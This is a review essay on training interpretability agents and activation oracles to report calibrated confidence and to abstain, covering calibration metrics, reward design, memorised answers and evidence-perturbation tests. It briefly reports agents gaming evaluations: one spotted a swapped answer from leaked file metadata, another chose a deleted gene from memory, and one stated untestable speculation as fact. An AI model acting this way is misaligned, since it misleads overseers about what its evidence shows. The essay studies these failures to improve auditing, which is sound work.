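# Training interpretability agents to abstain and to report how well the evidence supports their claims

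## Interpretability agents and the meaning of calibrated confidence

A neural network learns from data how to do a task, so the people who train it usually cannot say how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal parts and what each contributes to its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about them may widen as the models grow.

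Explaining a single component of a model can take many rounds of guessing, testing and revising, and since about 2024 several research groups have used language models to do this work. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on another model, the target model, and then writes an explanation of the target model's behaviour or internals. The agent's report can present a finding that rests on one lucky test in the same tone as a finding that survived ten, and a reader who cannot rerun the experiments cannot tell them apart. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. It is an open question whether this method can train agents to attach to each statement a probability that matches their evidence, and to decline to make the statement when the evidence is too weak.

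### From question to report

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their components include attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in information mainly from those with the highest weights. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still often study, has 144 heads. A circuit is the subset of a model's components that together carry out a particular task.

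Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that explains a circuit one component at a time. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, starts with a set of task prompts and the results of two routine measurements on ten of them: where the component's attention goes, and which words its output makes more likely (measured with the logit lens). In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments, stating the purpose of each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output.

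The instructions require one kind of experiment, activation patching, in which the program replaces the component's output on one prompt with its output on a different prompt and measures how the target model's prediction shifts. This tests whether the prediction depends on the information a head takes in, whereas attention weights show only where that information comes from. The loop ends when the agent writes a final hypothesis and requests no further experiments. The loop took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. The agent's trace is the full record of its experiments and their results.

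Haklay and colleagues print one run in some detail. The agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the task of continuing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the first results, the head put more than 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name. The agent wrote five hypotheses, ranging from a specific role in sentences about giving to a crude rule about word position, and tried other verbs, swapped names and scenes with three people. In its final report, it described a mechanism for identifying human recipients and said that removing the head's contribution lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. It also asserted that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the agent's tools could test. It stated both the measurement and the speculation as fact, without giving a probability for either. Its instructions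 were to state its conclusion once it believed the hypothesis was proven, and they did not include a request for a probability.

Other agents share the basic design. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also proposes competing hypotheses and tests them in a loop. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to reporting the strength of the evidence, because it explicitly labels each hypothesis as supported or refuted. But a hypothesis that barely passed one unreliable test gets the same label as one that passed a careful test. This matters because the agent most often went wrong during testing. On circuits built to have known answers, the stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses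 but then wrote incomplete test plans, ran broken code or left the matter unresolved. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, only 52% of the code executions ran without error.

### One claim about one head

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, another small research model, as a previous-token head, meaning that at each position it copies information from the token immediately before. Later components use the information such heads copy to recognise repeated patterns. Suppose an agent investigates this head and reports, "Head 2.6 copies the previous token. Confidence: 0.9."

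The sentence is a claim, meaning one checkable statement in a report, and the number is the agent's confidence, the probability it assigns to that claim. When Haklay and colleagues ran their agent on this head, its experiments did not consistently show the pattern, so they checked 150 passages of ordinary text themselves. The previous token received the most attention in 42% of them, so 0.9 looks high, though how high depends on what "copies the previous token" means. An agent that remembers the published label might also write 0.9 whatever its experiments showed.

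### Activation oracles

A different kind of explainer skips the experiments. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's internal activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token as it processes text. In the design of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the user runs the target model on some text, saves activation vectors from one layer, and writes the oracle a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question. Early in the oracle's own processing, the code adds each saved vector $v_i$ to the oracle's internal vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

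$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The saved vector keeps its direction but is rescaled to the length of the vector already there, so that activations from different sources reach the oracle at a scale it can use. The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a target model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the words just before or after the saved activations.

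The oracle then answers directly. It could perhaps tell a user which word came before a given token, but it could not patch head 2.6 and observe the effect. There is also no trace to inspect, only the activations and the answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish such explainers from models that explain themselves because the oracle is technically a separate model, though they note that many oracles start as copies of their target. An agent can also use an oracle as a tool, and Karvonen and colleagues also tested theirs this way.

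In one test, the target model was hiding a secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. It was better than the alternatives but still wrong about four times in five, so a user would want to know which of its answers to believe.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of its claims that are correct, so nine in ten of the claims it makes at 0.9 should be correct. A single claim cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If an agent claims at 0.9 that head 2.6 copies the previous token and the claim turns out to be wrong, that alone does not show that 0.9 was too high, because one in ten such claims should be wrong.

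Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct claims from incorrect ones. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse, so researchers use several measures. For $N$ claims that someone has marked as correct or incorrect, $c_i$ is the confidence of claim $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the claims into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of claims $n_b$ in it:

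$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Draw one correct and one incorrect claim at random, with confidences $C^+$ and $C^-$. AUROC is the chance that the correct claim has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

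$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

Suppose three agents each make ten claims about attention heads, and six of each agent's claims are correct. The flat agent reports a confidence of 0.6, its average accuracy, for every claim. The sorting agent reports 0.8 for five claims, of which four are correct, and 0.4 for the other five, of which two are correct. The inflated agent reports 0.95 for its six correct claims and 0.85 for its four wrong ones.

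| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated, but it gives head 2.6 the same 0.6 it gives everything else, so its scores can't help a reader with time to recheck three claims choose which three. ECE cannot distinguish it from the sorting agent. The inflated agent has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it orders the claims perfectly, so a reader with some claims already marked right or wrong could correct its numbers by rescaling them. Rescaling can't help the flat agent, because its scores would all still be equal. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that rescaling cannot change the order of the scores. They report ECE and AUROC together because a method can get a low ECE by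 always giving a number near its overall accuracy.

The Brier score does distinguish the flat agent from the sorting agent, but only by 0.04 (0.24 against 0.20). In its standard decomposition, the score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a constant set by overall accuracy (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the average. It accounts for the difference between the agents because it is zero for the flat agent and 0.04 for the sorting agent.

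Real confidence signals differ in the same way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence models state in words with confidence measured from their behaviour and from their internal states. The three ECE values were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to separate statistically. The behavioural signal nevertheless had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one, a difference that comparing ECE alone would have missed. The pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal.

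All these measures also need many marked claims, and interpretability has few. The six published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used contain 143 components in total, and the benchmark of Khan and colleagues has 163. If 143 claims are spread over ten bins, each bin holds about fourteen. In the middle of the confidence range, even a perfectly calibrated agent would by chance show gaps of around ten percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues could collect 6,000 samples for each method and oracle because every question in their secret-word task has an exact answer.

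### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. For the running example, the trainer would have the agent produce several reports on head 2.6, some claiming with confidence 0.9 that it copies the previous token, others claiming it at 0.4 or proposing another role altogether. A scoring procedure gives each report a number, its reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, the trainer compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group by subtracting the group's mean $\bar{R}$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

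$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Training then makes reports with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The model learns only from how its own reports scored against each other, not from an ideal report. If every report in the group has a confidence of 0.9, the comparison can't show whether 0.4 would have been better.

This problem occurs in practice, at least in mathematics. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths questions from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder test set than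 on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The reward had made the model somewhat more like the flat agent. Unlike maths answers, most claims about attention heads can't be checked automatically, so there is no particular reason to expect interpretability to be easier.

### Who has asked for it

The explicit calls for calibration training come from work on activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues list lack of calibration as one limitation of their oracle, which never learned to express uncertainty and so often answers even when its confidence is low. They suggest reinforcement learning as one possible improvement but don't specify a reward.

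In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles on problems further from their training and found that they gave vague answers, or confidently wrong ones when pressed for specifics. While the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the forum post on the same experiments, reports that 49.4% of answers were generic and calls for explicit calibration training, so that an oracle expresses uncertainty instead of making up an answer. Torrielli and colleagues list the lack of this training among three fixable causes that Jakkli and colleagues identified.

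Vagueness is itself a problem for calibration, because a probability means nothing when it is attached to a statement that nobody can mark right or wrong. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any maths problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) have since changed the training data, which modestly but significantly reduced both vagueness and hallucination.

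An oracle's confidence applies to one answer to one question, whereas an agent's confidence in its claim about head 2.6 would have to reflect a dozen or more tool calls, some of which may have failed or returned evidence against the claim.

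## The difference between a true claim and a supported one

Suppose an agent reports, "Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. Confidence: 0.95." Human researchers described this head in 2022, and a language model that saw their paper in training could write the same sentence before running any experiment. The 0.95 would be a good estimate of whether the claim is true, but the reader couldn't learn from it what the agent's experiments showed. Evidential support is how strongly the results in the trace favour the claim, apart from what the agent already believed or remembered.

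### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule keeps the two quantities apart. For a claim $C$ and experimental results $E$,

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\neg C\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the claim is true given the results. The right side multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are if the claim is true than if it is false. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores factual statements with the same rule in logarithms, so the log prior odds and the log likelihood ratio are added. An agent's confidence is the posterior odds written as a probability, and the evidential support for its claim is the likelihood ratio.

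An agent that remembers the paper on head 9.9 might start at a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If its only patching run crashes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent should still report 0.95. A second agent has never seen the paper and starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. It runs good experiments, whose results are 20 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Its posterior odds are 20 to 9, so it should report 0.69, which is lower than the first agent's number even though only the second agent's experiments produced any evidence.

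A user who only wants to know whether to rely on the claim should prefer the 0.95. But a reader who already knows the paper and takes the 0.95 as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice. The main use for these agents is also on models nobody has studied, where there is no paper to recall.

### What a correctness label rewards

If a trainer marks each claim right or wrong and rewards the agent by the Brier score, the agent does best by reporting its posterior probability that the claim is true. This reward encourages the agent to use its experiments whenever they would change that probability. But when the agent is already sure of the answer from memory, it gets the same reward whether it runs good experiments, bad ones or none.

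Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that a better grader can't fix this by reading the trace. For any trace and answer, they construct two agents that produce both, but only one would change its answer if the data changed. Any score computed from the original run alone must be the same for both agents.

They also measured the problem on 18 questions in single-cell biology. Claude-based agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of the answers were correct and also changed appropriately when the researchers removed or reversed the evidence. In one run, the researchers deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that it was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

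Calibration doesn't guarantee sensitivity to evidence either. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, give a language model the same question with different subsets of the relevant evidence. Let $c$ be the model's confidence given one subset, $p^*$ its true chance of answering correctly from it, and $e = c - p^*$ the error. The mean squared error splits in two:

$$\text{mean}(e^2) = \text{mean}_i\bigl(\bar e_i^{\,2}\bigr) + \text{mean}_i\bigl(\text{Var}_i(e)\bigr)$$

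Here $\bar e_i$ is the average error over the subsets for question $i$, and $\text{Var}_i(e)$ is the variance of the error across those subsets. The means on the right are over questions, each weighted by its number of subsets. The second term is zero only if confidence changes by exactly as much as $p^*$ does whenever the evidence changes. Calibration does not limit the second term. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time when it has patching results and 30% of the time when it doesn't, in equal numbers of cases. If it always reports 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.09.

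Even an agent with no error in either term would report a mix of evidential support and prior knowledge, because $p^*$ depends on both. If the model has memorised a circuit, $p^*$ is near 1 with any subset of the evidence, so reporting 0.95 every time is close to ideal.

### Memorised circuits and disputed labels

The best evidence that this matters in interpretability comes from Haklay and colleagues. They tested whether their agent could reproduce published explanations of six circuits:

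| Task | Target model | Published circuit | Roles described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a date range with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
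| Say what a labelled box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A second language model, GPT-5, judged which published role each of the agent's explanations matched. The researchers also ran a one-shot baseline, in which Claude Opus 4.1 received ready-made measurements on ten prompts and wrote its explanation in a single pass, with no way to test a hypothesis or request more data. It did about as well as the agent. Perhaps the standard measurements are enough for these circuits, or perhaps neither system needed much evidence to find the published answer.

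There are signs that Claude Opus 4.1 drew on its memory of published work. When the researchers asked it to describe the gift circuit in GPT-2 small without running anything, the answer they print named all 16 heads in five of the six groups, and wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This was not obvious from the agent's work, because Claude never said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary, and it still made mistakes. On the box task, Claude said each time that it did not know the published circuit, but it often guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one.

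To see how much the experiments contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled values into the tool results for the gift task. Accuracy fell little until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell substantially, so the agent was not simply reciting the paper. At lower noise levels, though, they could not tell whether the agent was filling gaps from memory or could still see the pattern. They measured only accuracy, so the test can't show whether the agent would have reported lower confidence as its evidence got worse.

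Haklay and colleagues studied evaluation, but their results suggest a problem for training too. If the answer key comes from published papers that the agent has read, the agent can predict the key better from memory than from any experiment. Training with a proper scoring rule would then reward it for relying on memory over its experimental results.

The answer key may also be wrong. For example, the published label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M fits only 42% of the passages tested, but an agent that said so would lose marks. The problem is larger in the box task, whose circuit includes 40 "value fetcher" heads that should attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave that object their highest attention more than half the time. Head 14.13 did so in 2% of cases and head 15.5 in 90%, but both have the same label.

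Explainers that read activations directly have a similar weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports strong results on a commonly used test without any access to the target model's internals. The descriptions may often reflect what the describing model knows about the world rather than what the target model represents.

### When good evidence doesn't reach the conclusion

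Agents can also have the evidence and still get the answer wrong. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The researchers knew each fault, so they could work out which experiments would distinguish it from other possible causes. On networks where such an experiment existed, agents ran at least one in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one.

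The researchers then replayed recorded sessions to find where the reasoning failed. When they gave the models two candidate causes and the result each one predicted for every experiment, accuracy was 88% to 100%. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The likelihood ratio compares these predictions, so the models were failing at the step they need to state how well the evidence supports a claim.

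The models were even worse at recognising a ratio near 1. When the two causes predicted results too close to tell apart, the models correctly called the result uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer to the result.

The type of tool may make this worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that search tools make agents overconfident, and suggests this is because a search nearly always returns something, whereas faulty code often produces an error. An attention map is more like a search, because it always contains weights, whether or not they bear on the hypothesis.

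### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

How well an experiment supports a claim also depends on what the claim asserts. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, using refusal as an example.

- **Correlation.** A classifier can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. This shows that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that the layer produces it.
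- **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, a given change would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not establish a claim on a higher one. Counterfactual claims, the third rung, are easier to test in neural networks than in medicine because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. But the experimenter still has to decide what to hold fixed, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

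The same paper also includes a pilot study of how often interpretability papers word their claims too strongly. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers. It assigned a rung to each claim's method and, using a list of typical phrases, a rung to its wording. "Predicts" counted as correlation, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as the top rung. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than their method, and 12.4% had wording two rungs higher.

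I would not lean on the exact figure, a reader might say, and the study gives good grounds for that caution.

Seven language models repeated the coding with the same instructions, and the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Their agreement on the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the researchers' preset target of 0.6. People checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". The paper's own checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of correlation, but the study put it on the top rung. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

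Still, agents learn to write from papers like these. "Head 2.6 copies the previous token" sounds like it describes a mechanism, and an attention map alone can't support that claim.

### A report format

Several papers have built parts of a report format for interpretability agents, but no published work sets out a full one. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits an agent's result into separate claims, cites the steps of the trace that bear on each, and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a ledger that ties every fact to its source and to the thing it describes. In its example, reading the amount of one card charge establishes nothing about another charge, even if the amounts match. Likewise, patching head 2.5 establishes nothing about head 2.6. The checklist from Joshi and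 colleagues adds the kind of evidence, the alternatives not ruled out, and the models and inputs the claim applies to.

A report on head 2.6 might look like this. The attention figures in the first and last rows are real, and the rest is invented for illustration.

| Claim | Kind | Experiments cited | Scope | Confidence, or reason for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token gets the most attention in at least a third of passages | Correlation | Attention maps: 42% of 150 passages | Ordinary text | 0.98 |
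| Replacing the head's output makes the correct name less likely | Intervention | Two patching runs with opposite results | Gift prompts | Abstain: conflicting evidence |
| Without this head, the model would have answered "John" | Counterfactual | None | One prompt | Abstain: too little evidence |
| The head has one role, copying the previous token | Mechanism | Attention maps, as above | All text | Abstain: no simple description |

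What an agent should do after abstaining depends on why it abstained. If it has too little evidence, it should run more experiments, and if its results conflict, it should check why. If an attention head does several unrelated things, more experiments may only confirm that no short description fits. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built could not report this, because its instructions required a single hypothesis covering most of the prompts.

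Models may also not handle missing and conflicting evidence equally well, and a single "not sure" option would hide that difference. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence fell when information was missing but did not respond properly when the evidence conflicted.

The results from Gogleva and colleagues suggest adding one more field, where the agent records what it expected to see in each experiment if the claim were true and if it were false. If the two predictions are the same, the experiment can't support the claim.

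### Testing whether confidence follows the evidence

An agent could still produce a report in this format by remembering the answer and attaching citations. A tester can check for this by changing the evidence and seeing whether the agent's confidence changes. Zhang and Li edited their biology data in three ways. They made harmless changes such as reordering the cells, removed the deciding evidence, or reversed that evidence so that a different answer became correct. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance. They also had to clean the files because one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the metadata.

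For an interpretability agent, the tester could delete the patching results, weaken them with noise as Haklay and colleagues did, or substitute another head's results. Editing a recorded trace and asking the agent for a new confidence estimate would take less work than rerunning the investigation. The tester would have to change all the affected results together so that they don't contradict each other. Hiding the names of the model and its heads might also help. When Zhang and Li hid gene names, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93% on ten tasks.

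Tests on other kinds of agent have found that their confidence and behaviour respond too little to changes in the evidence. Lin and colleagues withheld one decisive record from agents doing simulated office work, and the agents still went ahead in about half of cases. Li and colleagues measured how well changes in a model's confidence correlate with changes in its chance of being right as it receives more evidence. For the stated confidence of one large model, Kimi K2.6, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.41 on three datasets, though training on questions with some of the evidence removed produced a confidence signal that did better.

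Agents can also respond too much to tool results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents often adopt corrupted results, sometimes after questioning them in their reasoning. Rewarding an agent for following every swapped result could therefore train it to accept results it should doubt.

Bayes' rule gives a better target than simply changing the answer. Suppose the substituted results are ten times more probable if the claim is false. The agent that remembers the paper should drop from 0.95 to 0.66, and the agent that started at 0.1 should drop to about 0.01. Neither the starting points nor the drops in probability match, but the change in log-odds is the same for both:

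$$\log\frac{c_{\text{with}}}{1-c_{\text{with}}} - \log\frac{c_{\text{without}}}{1-c_{\text{without}}} = \log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

Here $c_{\text{with}}$ and $c_{\text{without}}$ are the agent's confidence with and without the results $E$. The subtraction cancels the effect of whatever the agent remembered and leaves the support from $E$. If other results stay in the trace, the probabilities on the right-hand side are conditional on them.

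Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio for most real patching runs, so the test can usually check only the direction and rough order of the changes in confidence. Removing a decisive experiment should lower an agent's confidence more than removing a redundant one, and a tester can check that without knowing what the head does.

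## What prompting and resampling achieve without training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and developers can get a confidence score from a language model with less. They can ask the model for a number, calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, or run it several times and count how often the answers agree. Training an agent is only worthwhile if the trained agent outperforms these methods.

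The most careful comparison is on activation oracles, which answer questions but run no experiments. Torrielli and colleagues tested five methods on four oracles, built from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Each target model had learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without writing the word itself. The researchers sent each target model 100 messages, such as "Hint me", and saved its activations at the last ten tokens of each message. They then gave the oracle each set of activations with three separate questions about the secret word, which made 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The oracle never saw the target model's text, so without the activations it could not be right more than one time in twenty.

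### Five ways to get a confidence score

Suppose the secret word is "blue" and the oracle answers "blue".

**Answer probability.** As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers let the oracle write its most probable answer, then multiplied the probabilities of the tokens $x_t$ that spell the answer word:

$$c = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

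This takes a single run. The result can be too low because the oracle may split its probability among several ways of writing the same answer.

To measure confidence by agreement, the researchers asked the same question twenty times with some randomness in the sampling. They took the most common answer word as the answer and its share of the twenty responses as the confidence. If "blue" came back 15 times, the confidence was 0.75.

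After the oracle answered, the researchers asked it to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, then divided that number by 100.

**Scored labels.** The researchers asked about confidence again but offered five labels, from "very low" to "very high". They calculated the probability the oracle gave to each label, without having it write a reply. In the main comparison, they used the probability of "very high" as the confidence.

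**Forced choice.** The researchers took all 20 candidate words and calculated the log probability $s_j$ that the oracle gave to each word $j$ as its answer. They then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1:

$$c_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{20} e^{s_k}}$$

The word with the highest $c_j$ became the answer, and $c_j$ its confidence.

The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest value on the four oracles, with agreement measured at the default level of randomness.

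| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Scored labels | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number a model writes is close to useless. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on essentially every sample, and Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher numbers on average when it was wrong. In two samples where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen oracle wrote 100 both times, although only one answer was right. Agreement among resampled answers was 0.75 for the right answer and 0.10 for the wrong one.

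Scored labels work better than written ones because they use each label's probability, which the written answer leaves out. The most likely label was "very high" on nearly every sample, so an oracle that wrote out its most likely label would look equally confident every time. But the probability of that label varied. An oracle that gives "very high" a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.5 on another would write the same words both times, while the probabilities still show which answer is safer to trust. Torrielli and colleagues think chat models tend to write high confidence regardless of the activations. If so, training might only need to get an existing signal into the text, which is more encouraging than having to create one, though the labels were poorly calibrated on some oracles.

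### What a list of candidates adds

Picking from 20 words is easier than naming one freely, but the size of the gain is still informative. Of the oracles' wrong free-text answers, 98% to 100% contained none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On those same samples, they picked the right word 32% to 48% of the time under forced choice.

The explanation is surface form competition, in which generic answers take up probability that would otherwise go to the right one. Forced choice removes the generic answers, and it identified the right word in about a quarter of the samples where none of the twenty resampled answers had named it. So an oracle can hold information that doesn't appear in its answers even when a user asks many times.

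The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* had found a hint of this on a much smaller test. Each of its 15 questions gave four possible reasons why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. An oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text at that point.

An auditor who can list the possible answers should therefore use forced choice. With forced choice, the oracles were right at least 90% of the time on the half of their answers with the highest confidence.

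### Free answers and labelled examples

When nobody can list the possible answers in advance, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among resampled answers to measure confidence. The calibration of this measure depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a low temperature, the oracle keeps giving the same answer, so agreement is high even when the answer is wrong. On Gemma-2-9B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75. The best temperature for Qwen3-8B was 1.0.

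The researchers needed only five secret words with known answers to choose a reasonable temperature, which they set so that average agreement on those words matched average accuracy. The gain can be small, as on Gemma-3-27B, where choosing the temperature this way lowered ECE only from 0.135 to 0.124. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

With more labelled data, an auditor can instead rescale the answer probability, by fitting a function that turns raw scores into better calibrated ones. This gives similar results from one run. When the researchers fitted the function on a random half of the samples and tested it on the rest, almost every method looked well calibrated. On Qwen3-8B, a standard rescaling reduced the written number's ECE from 0.58 to 0.009. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.52, so the rescaled number behaved almost like that of the flat agent in the ten-claim example.

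The random split also made the test easier, because the same secret words appeared in both halves. When the researchers fitted the function on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the written number's ECE on Qwen3-8B was about 0.22. In the same test, rescaling made agreement slightly worse, raising its ECE from 0.06 to 0.09. Some words are much harder than others. The Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. Rescaling carried over to new words much better on Qwen3.6-27B.

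A skeptic might expect interpretability agents to face the harder version of the problem, because their labelled examples come from circuits that people already understand, while users want explanations of circuits that nobody understands.

An auditor looking for a hidden objective may have neither candidates nor labelled examples. In that case, ranking the answers well matters more than assigning exact probabilities, because the auditor can check the most confident answers by hand. Answer probability and agreement both rank answers well, with an AUROC of at least 0.67 on every oracle.

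*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer et al.) used agreement as a filter on the same kind of task, taking ten samples per question and keeping an answer only if at least 80% of them agreed. Accuracy was 46.6% without the filter. With it, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. By these figures, the filter discarded roughly three in five of the correct answers. The filter may suit an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but not one who needs to know whether a model is hiding anything.

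They also found that a poor decision threshold can make an oracle's accuracy understate how well it distinguishes cases. One oracle classified whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning slanted to please the user. It nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 0.50. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues conclude that poor thresholds largely explain earlier reports of near-chance performance. They may not explain everything, since the forum post reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on its own small sycophancy test, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

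### Agents that run analyses

An interpretability agent makes many decisions before it writes an answer, and existing designs give it little room to express doubt. Khan and colleagues prompt their agent to prefer "refute" when a test result is ambiguous. If no hypothesis is supported after three rounds, the agent keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation of the component. It must still assign that component a role in the classification stage, and the prompt for the final summary states that all components "have been validated".

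Without such a structure, agents may skip the tests. Khan and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which ran a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12 cases, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from examples without loading the model.

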